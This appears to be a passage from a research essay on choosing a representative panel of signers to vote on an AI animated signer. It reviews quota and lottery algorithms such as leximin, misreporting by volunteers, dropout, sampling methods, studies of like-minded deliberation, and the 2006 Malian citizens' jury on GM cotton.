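The usual quotas on age, gender and region do not correct for opponents volunteering more readily than supporters. If a group is evenly split and opponents volunteer twice as readily in every age band and region, a panel with perfect demographics is still two-thirds opposed. Some organizers therefore set quotas on opinions. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel with quotas for concern about climate change and for political views, and notes that organizers have seldom set quotas on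 political views. A similar quota for signers would need a good survey of what they think about AI signing, and that survey would have the same problem of finding signers and getting them to respond.

### Quotas and their price

Quotas make the panel resemble the group by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 100 people volunteer, 80 of them graduates, and the panel has ten seats for graduates and ten for everyone else. Each graduate has a 12.5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 50% chance, whereas a plain lottery would give everyone 20%.

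Whether this is unfair to the graduates depends on whether one counts from the invitation or from the point of volunteering. Suppose organizers wrote to 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, and 8% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates volunteered. When the letters went out, a graduate's chance of ending up on the panel was 8% × 12.5%, or 1%, and a non-graduate's was 2% × 50%, also 1%. The quotas made up for the difference in volunteering, but quotas do this only on average and only for the categories they cover. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) tested a selection method then in common use and found that individuals' overall chances ranged from less than half to 1.3 times an equal share, even though the panels met their quotas.

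Quotas are harder to satisfy when there are several at once. Suppose a panel of 20 signers must have ten northerners and ten southerners, and also ten people who learned to sign in early childhood and ten who learned later. The number of southern early learners must then equal the number of northern late learners. Suppose 171 people volunteer: 60 northern early learners, 60 southern late learners, 50 southern early learners, and one northern late learner. At most one of the 50 southern early learners can serve, and only if the northern late learner serves too. Real panels often have 20 to 30 such quotas, and in the worst case a computer could take impracticably long even to check whether any valid panel exists.

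Quotas are also hard to set for very small subgroups. If deafblind signers make up 5% of the group, their proportional share of a 25-seat panel is 1.25 seats. One seat leaves a single person to speak for all deafblind signers, while three seats give them 12% of the votes. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines whether groups too small for a seat on every panel can get their share over a series of panels. That approach suits a permanent assembly but does little for a veto, because a seat on next year's panel gives deafblind signers no say over the feature being judged now.

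Panels are even more likely to miss people who belong to several small groups. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) summarizes a policy brief from an EU-funded research project, which warns that assemblies can look diverse while overlooking people with overlapping disadvantages. Quotas for every combination of traits are impractical because six yes-or-no traits already produce 64 combinations, which is more than the number of seats on most panels.

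### Making the chances as equal as possible

Until about 2020, selection programs typically added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. These programs found panels that met the quotas, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues replaced this approach with leximin, which makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on.

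The number of valid panels is usually far too large to list, so the program builds a short list instead. It starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then finds the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it to the list, and works out the lottery again. It repeats this until no remaining panel would make the lottery fairer. The lottery is then provably as fair as the quotas permit, and the program draws one panel from it.

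Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with an older program on ten real pools from six organizations in Europe and North America. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In one pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% with the older program and 2.6% with leximin. The people whom the older program nearly excluded had many traits that were common in the pool. Among signers, they might be the retired, urban association members who volunteer most readily.

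The method also makes the last step of the draw easy to check. For a panel in Michigan, the organizers converted the leximin lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and chose one by drawing three digits with lottery machines on a live broadcast. Each volunteer could count how many of the 1,000 panels included them. A company or association that wanted to choose the members would find this stage hard to rig, but it could still influence who joined the pool.

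### Volunteers who lie about themselves

Organizers usually have to take volunteers' word for their traits, and unequal chances give people a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real panel. A climate panel has eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned, so each of them has a chance of about 8%. If one of them pretends to be less concerned, that person competes with the four who really are for two seats and has a 40% chance. No selection method can remove this incentive, because correcting a lopsided pool always means giving better odds to the people who are scarce in it.

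Leximin makes the problem worse because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. In the invented pool of 171 signers, it puts the lone northern late learner on every panel, since that is the only way to give the 50 southern early learners even a 2% chance each. If this person is really a 51st southern early learner who lied, the lie raised their chance of serving from zero to 100%. Had everyone told the truth, the pool would have had no northern late learner, and none of the 51 could have served.

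Researchers have proposed several alternatives. One, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise that they call Goldilocks. It minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. A fourth method, maximum entropy, makes every valid panel equally likely. Applied to the pool of 171 signers, the four methods give these chances:

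| Method | Lone northern late learner | Each of 50 southern early learners | Each of the other 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| Goldilocks | 83% | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 66% | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| Minimax | 16% | 0.3% | 16.4% |

Minimax gives a liar the least to gain, but it leaves 50 honest people with almost no chance of selection. Goldilocks did better on real data than it does here. In seven of the nine pools that Baharav and Flanigan tested, the highest and lowest chances of selection it gave volunteers were both within 10% of the best achievable. But in four of the nine, the quotas were so tight that any method would have guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat.

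For a small group, looser quotas may therefore matter more than better software. If the panel of signers could have 9 to 11 people in each category instead of exactly ten, two southern early learners could serve without any northern late learner. A larger pool also helps, but a small group may not have more volunteers.

Organizers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually seem to act alone and tend to claim membership of more marginalized groups, especially when the claim is hard to verify. For a panel of signers, an organizer can confirm someone's address, but the age at which a person learned to sign is harder to prove, and an opinion about AI cannot be checked at all. The traits that matter most for judging the animated signer are among the easiest to fake. Signers also know one another, so a campaign could coordinate its supporters' answers more easily than in a national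 lottery.

### Traits that no quota covers

Statistics on signers are scarce, so many of their traits would have no quota. Leximin has a weakness in handling such traits, because its final lottery contains only a few of the valid panels.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, developed a practical program for maximum-entropy selection. The idea is simple to explain. Draw a panel at random from the pool, discard it if it breaks a quota, and repeat until one fits. Done literally, this could take forever, so their program counts the valid panels in a clever order and reaches the same result faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. The eight failures all had at least eight categories of quotas.

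To test traits without quotas, de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one category, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels satisfied them anyway. In many cases, none of the panels on leximin's short list did, so the chance was zero. Maximum-entropy panels satisfied the removed quotas more often and contained about a tenth more distinct combinations of traits, but volunteers' chances of selection were less equal. Across 47 pools, the unluckiest volunteer's chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under leximin.

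A second version of the program largely avoids this trade-off. It aims for leximin's individual chances but spreads them over as many different panels as possible, which restores nearly all the diversity. But it is slow, and with leximin's chances as its target it finished on only 48 of the 86 problems. De Azevedo and Gölz also proved that the simpler version resists misreporting as well as any method can, if the pool meets certain conditions. Small pools may not meet those conditions, and a liar in the invented pool of 171 would still have a 66% chance of being selected.

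Organizers can use this kind of software without specialist help. Flanigan and Volić (2026) report in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that organizers drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 with Panelot, a free website run by the researchers who developed the algorithms. De Azevedo and Gölz are adding the maximum-entropy method to it.

### Members who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected dropout records from 22 Canadian and three American assemblies for *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Dropout was higher among younger members, Indigenous members and racial minorities, and among those with insecure housing or little schooling. Organizers often select alternates, but they have to do so before they know who will leave.

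Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. On real data, their method kept panels more representative than the usual rules of thumb did, and it needed fewer alternates. Their calculation assumes that members drop out independently, because people drawn from a large population are unlikely to know each other. But signers often know each other, and an association could ask its supporters to boycott the panel.

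Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) drop that assumption in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*. Their method picks a panel that should hold up even if members leave together and the estimated dropout rates are somewhat wrong. It also keeps every volunteer's chance of being selected between a minimum and a maximum that the organizer sets. In their tests, however, guarding against too much did more harm than guarding against too little.

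A slow process can replace members who leave midway, but a jury that sits for four days has no time to do so. The energy panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios* recruited seven new members after others had left and briefed them for a day, with help from five existing members.

Dropouts also make a fixed threshold harder to reach. Suppose a block needs 30 votes on a panel of 45, and five members fail to appear. If the threshold stays at 30, a block now needs three quarters of those present. With 60% of signers opposed, the chance of a block falls from 22% to under 4%. The rule should therefore set the threshold as a share of the votes cast, and require a minimum attendance so that a boycott cannot leave the decision to a few people.

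### Sampling a group that has no list

All of the methods so far start with random invitations, which require a sampling frame. Getting one can be awkward even for a whole population. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organizers of a national assembly first choose municipalities and then ask them for names. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops ways to sample fairly using few municipalities, and proposes that a larger municipality should never receive fewer letters than a smaller one. There is no such register of signers, so organizers would have to find them another way.

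A screening survey contacts members of the public at random and asks whether they belong to the group. In principle this gives every signer a known chance of being contacted, but it is very expensive for a rare group. If 5% of the signers who got a letter volunteered, a pool of 40 would require reaching 800 signers. At one signer per 2,750 residents, that would take 2.2 million letters. Adding a question to an existing large survey would be cheaper, as would sending more letters to areas where the census counted more signers.

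Screening for a rare trait also produces many false positives. Suppose one non-signer in a thousand wrongly ticks the box, by mistake or to get a paid place. Every 2,750 people who answer would then include one real signer and nearly three false ones. A short conversation in sign language would catch most of the false ones, but someone would have to decide who signs well enough to count. The letters also have to be usable by people whose first language is not English, and a telephone survey would miss many signers.

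Venue sampling recruits people where they gather. Organizers list places and times, such as Deaf clubs, signed church services and festivals, then pick some at random and invite, say, every fifth person who arrives. Someone who goes to a club every week is over four times as likely to be there on a given day as someone who goes monthly. Organizers can ask people how often they attend and give regulars a lower chance in the final draw. Nothing can correct for signers who never go, who may include the isolated patients with the most to gain from an animated signer. The associations that run the clubs also gain some control over access to the panel.

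Respondent-driven sampling works through personal contacts. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced it in 1997 to study drug users, another group with no register. Organizers start with a few varied members and give each a small number of numbered coupons to pass on. Each person who joins with a coupon gets coupons to pass on too. If ten people start and each person brings in two more, there are 310 participants after four rounds, and the influence of the original ten has started to fade.

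Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon. Suppose half of all signers have 30 signing friends and the other half have five. The first half would be about six times as likely to be recruited, and would make up 86% of the sample. In a survey, researchers correct for this by giving the answers of people with 30 friends one sixth the weight of answers from people with five. A panel cannot do that, because each member has one full vote. Organizers would have to make the correction in the draw, by giving a volunteer with 30 friends one sixth the chance of a volunteer with five. Volunteers would then have another reason to lie, since understating their number of friends would improve their chances of being drawn.

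The method also assumes that people pass coupons on roughly at random and that the whole group is connected in one network. Friends tend to share opinions, and a cluster of signers with few links to the rest may never receive a coupon. A campaign that opposes the animated signer could give its coupons only to people who agree with it, and the resulting chain would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary circle of friends.

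Since these methods miss different people, a panel on the animated signer should probably combine them. Organizers could add a question to a large national survey, sample Deaf venues across several regions, and start coupon chains from people outside the associations. They would ask each volunteer which routes could have reached them, and give a lower chance of selection to those reachable by several. Quotas for region and age could be fairly tight if the census provides usable figures. Those for age of learning to sign and association membership would have to be loose, since nobody knows the true shares and volunteers could misreport their own details.

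The resulting pool would probably be more varied than the membership of any one association. But nobody could calculate a given signer's chance of getting into it, so the binomial figures for a panel of 25 or 100 would be a best case. A live lottery could prove that the organizers drew fairly from the pool, but not that the pool resembled the signers of England and Wales.

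## Experiments on discussion among members of one group

A panel of signers could match its group exactly at the start and still differ from it by the end, because discussion changes minds. The members might question witnesses who can hear, but they would weigh the evidence only with each other. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of discussion, called enclave deliberation, does more good or harm.

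### Two predictions

The best-known pessimist is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He worries about group polarization, the tendency of a group's members to end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. Sunstein (2009) sees this tendency in terrorist networks and in everyday choices about what to eat and where to live.

*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) summarizes two mechanisms that psychologists have proposed. One works through arguments. Suppose 20 of 25 panel members dislike the animated signer at first. An opponent who arrived with two objections hears ten more and few replies, so she becomes surer of her view. The other works through reputation. A member who somewhat likes the feature notices that the others approve of people who attack it, so he keeps quiet or goes along with them.

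Polarization is most likely when members believe they share an identity, when they are repeatedly reminded of it during discussion, and when they meet regularly without hearing rival views. Signers brought together as signers to judge an AI that signs fit the first two conditions. Four days of hearings with witnesses on both sides would avoid the third. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond also expect less polarization on questions too new for people to have a ready-made position, and AI signing may still be such a question.

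The optimists start from what happens to disadvantaged people in mixed groups. Mansbridge thought that such people need protected places to try out ideas among sympathetic listeners, but that they must also take those ideas to less friendly audiences. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued similarly, noting that feminists talking among themselves had coined terms such as "sexual harassment" for things the wider public had no name for. Karpowitz and Raphael (2014) argue in *Introduction to Deliberation, democracy, and civic forums* that political equality is sometimes best served when the least powerful citizens deliberate in their own forums. Sunstein partly agrees, because low-status people often stay quiet in mixed groups.

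Both predictions could come true for the same panel. An extreme view is also not always mistaken. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond point out that many Americans of the early 1800s thought it extreme to call for the abolition of slavery. So a panel that moves toward refusal has not necessarily reasoned badly. It matters more whether its members learned the facts and took the case for the feature seriously.

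### Groups that begin with one opinion

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the pessimistic prediction on 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative.

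Members of the same group also agreed with each other more after discussion. *Deliberative distortions* (2022) calls this homogenization and distinguishes it from polarization, because a group can converge without becoming more extreme. Convergence matters to a panel with a voting threshold. If 60% of the members oppose a feature and a block needs two thirds, the feature goes ahead unless discussion persuades a few more members to oppose it.

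Unlike the Colorado groups, a mini-public has balanced information, ground rules and a facilitator. In 2012, Finnish researchers tested like-minded groups under those conditions. They surveyed a random sample of 12,000 adults around Turku about immigration and excluded people with middling views. They then randomly assigned volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups, or a control group that only answered surveys. The 207 people who came to the discussions heard a factual briefing, and trained moderators read out rules about respecting others and giving reasons. The groups then talked for most of four hours.

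The researchers scored attitudes from 0 to 14, with higher scores for people friendlier to immigration. Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups moved away from the extreme, from 5.05 to 5.72, and had reached 6.15 three weeks later. Opponents in mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favorable, as Sunstein would predict, but only if they had learned nothing new. Like-minded and mixed groups learned about the same amount. Across all participants, the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%.

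These results are less reassuring when compared with the control group. Opponents who only filled in surveys also softened, by 0.49 points, so like-minded discussion may account for less than 0.2 points of the change on the day. Supporters in the control group became less supportive by 0.51 points, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more supportive, so talking among themselves moved supporters more than half a point toward their own extreme relative to the control group. Some opponents may also have given the answers they thought respectable. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found no differences in socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profiles between participants who had polarized and those who had moderated. Organizers therefore have no obvious way to pick members who won't polarize.

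A later Finnish experiment shows more clearly what rules and a moderator contribute. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how 187 Finnish speakers were put into like-minded groups in 2014 to discuss the position of Swedish, a minority language in Finland. All participants received the same neutral facts and talked for two hours. About half had a moderator who enforced rules on listening and giving reasons, and the rest talked freely. On another 14-point scale, free discussion widened the gap between supporters and critics of Swedish by 0.62 points, while moderated discussion narrowed it by 0.35. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern but adds little independent support, because it apparently uses the same experiment.

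A shift of 0.62 points is about 4% of the scale. It would change few votes, though one changed vote could reverse the result when a panel of 25 is split 13 to 12. Rules and a moderator look like a simple precaution, but a moderator who can calm a discussion can also steer it. The experiment tested the two only together, so it cannot separate their effects. The participants also belonged to the majority and were discussing a minority's language, so in the invented example they resemble hearing people discussing AI signing more than they do signers.

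### A shared identity without a shared opinion

All three experiments brought together people who already agreed. A group panel brings together people who share an identity or a situation but may agree about very little. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond complain that writers on enclaves often confuse these two kinds of group. They note that in a debate on immigration, Mexican-Americans share an ethnic identity and immigration lawyers share a professional position, but an organizer can't infer what any of them thinks from either fact.

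The distinction matters because both mechanisms of polarization need an initial majority that leans one way. Suppose signers are evenly split on the animated signer. In a fair draw of 25, the chance that 20 or more begin on the same side is about 0.4%. But if self-selection has left the pool two-thirds opposed, the chance rises to about 11%. A panel that lopsided would start out much like a group from Boulder. Self-selection can therefore tilt the panel, and discussion can then amplify the tilt. Organizers who cannot correct the pool can at least survey members on arrival and mix opinions at each table.

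Shared identity can also make members reluctant to disagree with one another, and the Finnish experiments probably understate this risk. The participants in the immigration study were strangers who had little time to develop loyalty to one another, and the researchers never told them how the groups were formed. Signers on a panel would know what they had in common, and some would have known each other for years. A member who defends the animated signer might have to face the same people at the Deaf club the following week.

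### Who speaks, and under which voting rule

If the optimists are right, people from a disadvantaged group should talk more when the dominant group is absent. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested this with women and men. They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women, and told some groups to decide by majority and the rest unanimously. Each group chose a rule for dividing the money its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors, such as letting everyone keep their own earnings, guaranteeing a minimum, or splitting everything equally. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average.

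In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20% each. The actual averages in mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

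A lone woman spoke least when the majority could outvote her. Requiring unanimity brought her close to an equal share of the talk, presumably because the group needed her agreement. But it also raised the share of a lone man, who already spoke as much as anyone under majority rule and now spoke far more than his equal share. Each cell in the table rests on only six to ten groups, so the individual percentages are rough.

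People who talked more also gained more influence. After the discussion, each participant named the most influential member of the group, and no woman who was alone among four men under majority rule came first. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant attribute part of this to interruptions. In majority-rule groups with few women, others interrupted the women with hostility more often than they encouraged them, and both the women and the group then saw the women as less authoritative.

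Women talked longest in all-female groups, and men gained nothing comparable from all-male ones. This is the best experimental evidence here for a panel limited to one group. Two or three signers on a general mini-public that votes by majority would be in roughly the same position as a lone woman in a group of men. They might be worse off, since a Deaf member who follows through an interpreter receives each remark slightly late and can easily miss the chance to reply. A panel of signers would largely avoid that problem.

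Extending the result from gender to deafness is a guess, though. All the participants were non-Hispanic white people, the groups had no moderator, and the researchers measured speech and influence but did not test whether all-female groups reasoned better.

The same dynamics can reappear inside a group panel. A single deafblind member among 24 sighted signers is in a small minority, and so is the only person who learned to sign at 40. A unanimity rule might protect them, but it might equally help a confident university graduate to dominate. It also fits badly with a veto, because a single member could then override all the others. Organizers could require broad agreement on the written reasons and then decide by majority vote, but these experiments do not show whether that would make the other members listen to the deafblind member.

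### A forum for people without broadband

The closest thing to a group panel among these studies met in Silicon Valley in October 2006. More than 40 cities were planning a shared wireless broadband network, mainly to help business and government offices. Two centers at Santa Clara University convened the panel, drawing its members from the kinds of people least likely to have fast internet at home. The panel followed the model of the Danish consensus conference, in which a small group of laypeople questions experts and then agrees on recommendations. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond compared the 12 panel members with 15 similar people who did not take part.

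The organizers chose participants from a pool of applicants rather than by lot. They distributed application forms through about 80 social service agencies and community organizations, received 95 applications, and selected people who were poor, African-American, Hispanic, elderly, disabled or living in rural areas. They rejected anyone who worked for or belonged to an organization that had taken a public position on the network. If applied to signers, the same rule would guard against an association taking control of the panel, but it could also exclude many of the group's most active members.

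The panel met over three weekends. Its members received a briefing paper beforehand, questioned 11 experts from industry, government and community organizations at a public hearing, and spent the last weekend agreeing on recommendations. The share of members who could explain the difference between broadband and dial-up rose from two thirds before the forum to over 90% a month after it, while the comparison group improved by only seven percentage points. No member could correctly rank the United States among rich countries for broadband use at the start, but three quarters could afterward. Members also came to trust other people more and to feel better qualified to take part in local politics, though their trust in local government did not change.

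The members' differences became more visible over time, whereas groupthink, in which members hide disagreement to keep the group united, should make them disappear. After the first weekend many members could not name anything they disagreed about, but by the end all 12 could. They argued longest about the role of private companies and whether poor households should get free service. Some members thought that people would not value what they had not paid for, or that a free service would be worse. Others refused to give up on free access. The panel settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security that paying customers would get.

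This is encouraging, but it is one panel of 12, and the evidence that it avoided groupthink comes mostly from its members' accounts of their discussions. Assignment to the panel or the comparison group was not strictly random, because it depended partly on who was free on the right weekends. Hammond directed one of the two centers that ran the forum, so the evaluation was not independent.

A veto poses a further difficulty because it gives the panel a yes-or-no question. The forum asked only one such question, whether governments should get involved in broadband at all, and the members quickly agreed on it. Their disagreements and compromises came from open questions about how governments should do it. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond acknowledge that closed questions might have led to a different outcome. A panel that can only block the animated signer or let it through has no compromise like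 the discounted tier available, so members who disagree have less reason to look for common ground. If the panel could attach conditions, as in the consent assemblies of Kyi and colleagues, its members would have something to work out together.

### When the decision counts

Almost none of these participants decided anything that mattered beyond their sessions. The Finnish groups discussed an issue and filled in questionnaires. Members of the Silicon Valley panel knew they were only giving advice. The groups of five made a binding choice, but only about their own modest earnings that day.

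Real power could improve the discussion or make it worse. A member who knows that a refusal will stop a product may read the evidence more carefully. She may also worry more about what other signers will think of her vote, which would strengthen the effect of reputation, although a secret ballot would weaken it again. Nobody had much reason to lobby the Finnish volunteers, but a panel with a veto might attract lobbying. A direct test would give two randomly drawn panels of signers the same evidence and tell only one that its verdict will take effect.

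Defenders of enclaves have also not proposed giving them the final say. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond consider the dangers manageable when members hear from outsiders before and after they talk among themselves. A few months after the Silicon Valley forum, its organizers presented its recommendations to 60 representatives of cities, community groups and broadband providers. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, likewise recommend enclave discussions as one stage in a larger conversation with the public or officials.

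A final veto would remove the later stage. Organizers could restore some of it by having the panel issue a draft verdict with reasons, then hear replies from the company, interpreters and patients who want the feature before it votes. This would lengthen the process and give the company another chance to apply pressure. But without it, if a weak argument persuaded everyone in the room, people with a reason to challenge it might never hear it.

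### Whether other members can learn from the panel

Lafont objected that signers who are not on the panel, and so miss the hearings, would have to defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching. This objection is somewhat weaker if they can learn from the panel what its members learned. Oregon has tried something similar with its Citizens' Initiative Review. A panel of 20 to 24 voters studies a ballot measure for four or five days and writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

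*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 survey experiments on such statements from Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents. The researchers showed some people the panel's statement and others either nothing or the official voter guide, then asked everyone whether various claims about the measure were true. Readers in every ethnic group gained knowledge. Women learned as much as men, and people without a college education learned as much as graduates.

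Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white ones. Among white respondents, those who had read a statement gave answers that were both correct and confident about ten percentage points more often than those who had not. Among Hispanic respondents, the difference was seven points. Neither lower faith in deliberation nor differences in earlier knowledge explained the gap.

Ársælsson and Gastil suspect that minority readers doubted whether the panel had considered people like them. About three quarters of Oregonians are white and not Hispanic, so a panel of two dozen would have only one or two members from any one minority. Women, who made up about half of each panel, showed no such gap. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the statements did not tell readers who had been on the panel. If the explanation is correct, signers should learn more from a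 statement by a panel of signers than from one by a general panel with a single Deaf member, but hearing readers might learn less.

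## Cases of panels drawn from one affected group

The 45 farmers who met in Sikasso, in southern Mali, in January 2006 were judging a technology that could change how they earned a living, whereas most people in these experiments had little at stake. The farmers rejected it unanimously, and the government then held back a law needed for the technology. Their jury had no legal power, but few real panels have come closer to exercising a group's veto.

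### The question before the farmers

Selva (2006) reported in *Mali farmers reject GM crops as attack on their way of life* that cotton brought in half of Mali's export earnings and that southern Mali grew two thirds of the country's cotton. The state's agricultural research institute and USAID, the American aid agency, had proposed a five-year plan to develop and sell genetically modified (GM) cotton. Bt cotton, the proposed variety, carries genes from a soil bacterium and makes a toxin that kills some of the insects that eat it. Supporters expected farmers to spray less and harvest more, while critics expected the seed to be expensive and impossible to save for the next year. Some people also worried about cottonseed oil, which most Malians cook with.

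The region's elected government, the Regional Assembly of Sikasso, called a workshop in June 2005, and the participants asked for a public debate. According to *A citizens' space for democratic deliberation on GMOs* (Pimbert, 2007), a steering committee from 15 institutions, including farmers' organizations, research bodies and government, took charge of the debate. The Assembly asked two researchers to lead the work, including Michel Pimbert, then at the International Institute for Environment and Development in London.

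The committee combined the citizens' jury with two local practices. One was a forum where villagers in the region questioned their mayors about missing money and poor services. The other was the palaver, a West African tradition of open-ended discussion that continues until people agree.

### From 269 farmers to 45

The organizers first drew a stratified random sample of farmers from all seven districts of the region. The sample had 269 farmers according to their later account, or 290 according to Pimbert's 2007 summary. The organizers then chose 45 jurors, about one in six, from this sample using further criteria rather than at random.

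According to a 2026 review for DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, at least 30% of the jurors had to be women, and the jury had to include small, medium and large producers. The organizers also considered age and membership of producers' organizations or unions. They reached the target for women by recruiting through women's farming associations but had no particular method for including young people. Pimbert acknowledges that local organizations helped with the selection. A farmer whom these organizations did not know or did not like may have had a poor chance of getting from the sample to the jury.

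The jury did not mirror the farming population, and the organizers did not intend it to. According to the jury's own verdict, large-scale producers made up 2% of Mali's farmers, which would be about one seat in 45, but they had at least seven. This makes the verdict more credible in one way. The jurors thought only large farms could profit from GM crops, so organizers who wanted an easy rejection would probably not have given them extra seats.

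### Five days of hearings

The jurors heard 14 witnesses, including biotechnology scientists, a representative of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and farmers from South Africa and India who had seen GM crops in use. Each witness spoke for about 45 minutes and then answered questions for about as long.

Between hearings, the jurors divided into four commissions: one of seven large producers, one of 14 medium producers, one of ten small producers and one of 14 women from farms of every size. Each commission could recall witnesses, and seven witnesses came back. T. J. Buthelezi, a South African who grew and supported Bt cotton, told the small producers that the seed cost three times as much as ordinary hybrid seed. All four commissions recalled two Indian women who had filmed farmers ruined by failed Bt cotton crops.

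The organizers estimate that about a fifth of the male jurors were uncomfortable with women taking part, and one said that women could not sensibly discuss technical questions. By the last day, he was praising the women's ideas. The women's commission had produced the most detailed alternatives to GM cotton, including organic cotton, sesame and training in pest control without chemicals. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody ran a comparison jury without separate commissions, but it fits the laboratory finding by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker that women speak more when men are absent. A panel of signers could use a similar design, with deafblind members or people who learned to sign late meeting separately before joining the full panel.

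### A unanimous verdict and its reasons

All four commissions opposed GM crops, and the full jury endorsed their recommendations. The commissions emphasized different things. Large producers worried that GM seed would divide villages between those who could afford it and those who could not, and that pollen drifting between fields would cause quarrels. Medium and small producers wanted farmers to control agricultural research. The women stressed local seed and traditional knowledge.

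The jury's unanimity is weaker evidence of opinion across the region than it looks. If 90% of the region's farmers would have rejected GM cotton after the same hearings, a fair draw of 45 would produce a unanimous jury less than 1% of the time. Unanimity would be more likely than not only if the share were above 98%. Farmers in Sikasso may have been that united, but the selection and the discussion could also explain the result. According to DemocracyNext, the jurors worked by consensus instead of voting, and the palaver tradition encourages people to reach agreement. Secret ballots before and after the hearings would have shown how much the jurors' opinions changed.

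The jurors' reasoning was mixed in quality. Some of their recommendations, published by Inf'OGM, a French monitoring service on GM organisms, are hard to fault. Mali's researchers lacked suitable laboratories, and they had already developed conventional seed that was sitting unused in storage. In another recommendation, the jurors object on ethical and religious grounds to putting an unfamiliar animal's gene into a plant. Farmers can legitimately raise this objection to GM crops in general, but the added genes in Bt cotton come from a bacterium. The jurors also heard about a GM potato that formed its tubers above ground when stressed by temperature. They concluded that scientists cannot predict how GM crops will behave, but one example is weak evidence for such a general claim.

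Pimbert's summary also quotes the jury as saying that GM crops are viable only for large producers. This is doubtful, because by 2010 about 80,000 farmers in neighboring Burkina Faso were growing Bt cotton on 260,000 hectares, an average of a little over three hectares each.

### Safeguards and missing witnesses

The organizers knew that people would question their neutrality, so they set up an oversight panel under Ousmane Sy, a former government minister. The panel approved the choice of jurors and witnesses, watched the hearings and met the organizers every evening. It found that the preparations had been neutral and balanced. The organizers also filmed the sessions and kept the recordings so that anyone could check them for bias, and seven local radio stations broadcast the proceedings live. Witnesses slept in different buildings from the jurors and could not talk to them outside the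 hearings. Swiss and Dutch aid agencies paid about 90% of the costs, so no company or campaign controlled the funding.

These are good rules for any group panel, and a company could copy most of them for a panel on the animated signer. Their one clear gap was that the organizers picked the members of the oversight panel. The organizers also wrote the fullest account of the event, and they describe themselves as longtime supporters of peasant movements. Selva's report on the verdict quotes Pimbert saying that company control over seed is "deeply disturbing to small farmers". He may well have been right, but a seed company reading that would not have believed he was a neutral organizer. If the jury's decision had been binding, the company would have had grounds to challenge it.

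Four important organizations turned down invitations to testify: Monsanto, which sold Bt cotton; the Syngenta Foundation, linked to another seed company; USAID; and the French cotton company DAGRIS. The foundation's director explained, "We are not going to participate in something we cannot control." Monsanto recommended Buthelezi, a farmer who defended its product, but a farmer could not answer questions about the company's contracts or unpublished trials. One member of the oversight panel counted equal numbers of witnesses for and against, but this did not make the two cases equal, because those with the most data had declined to testify.

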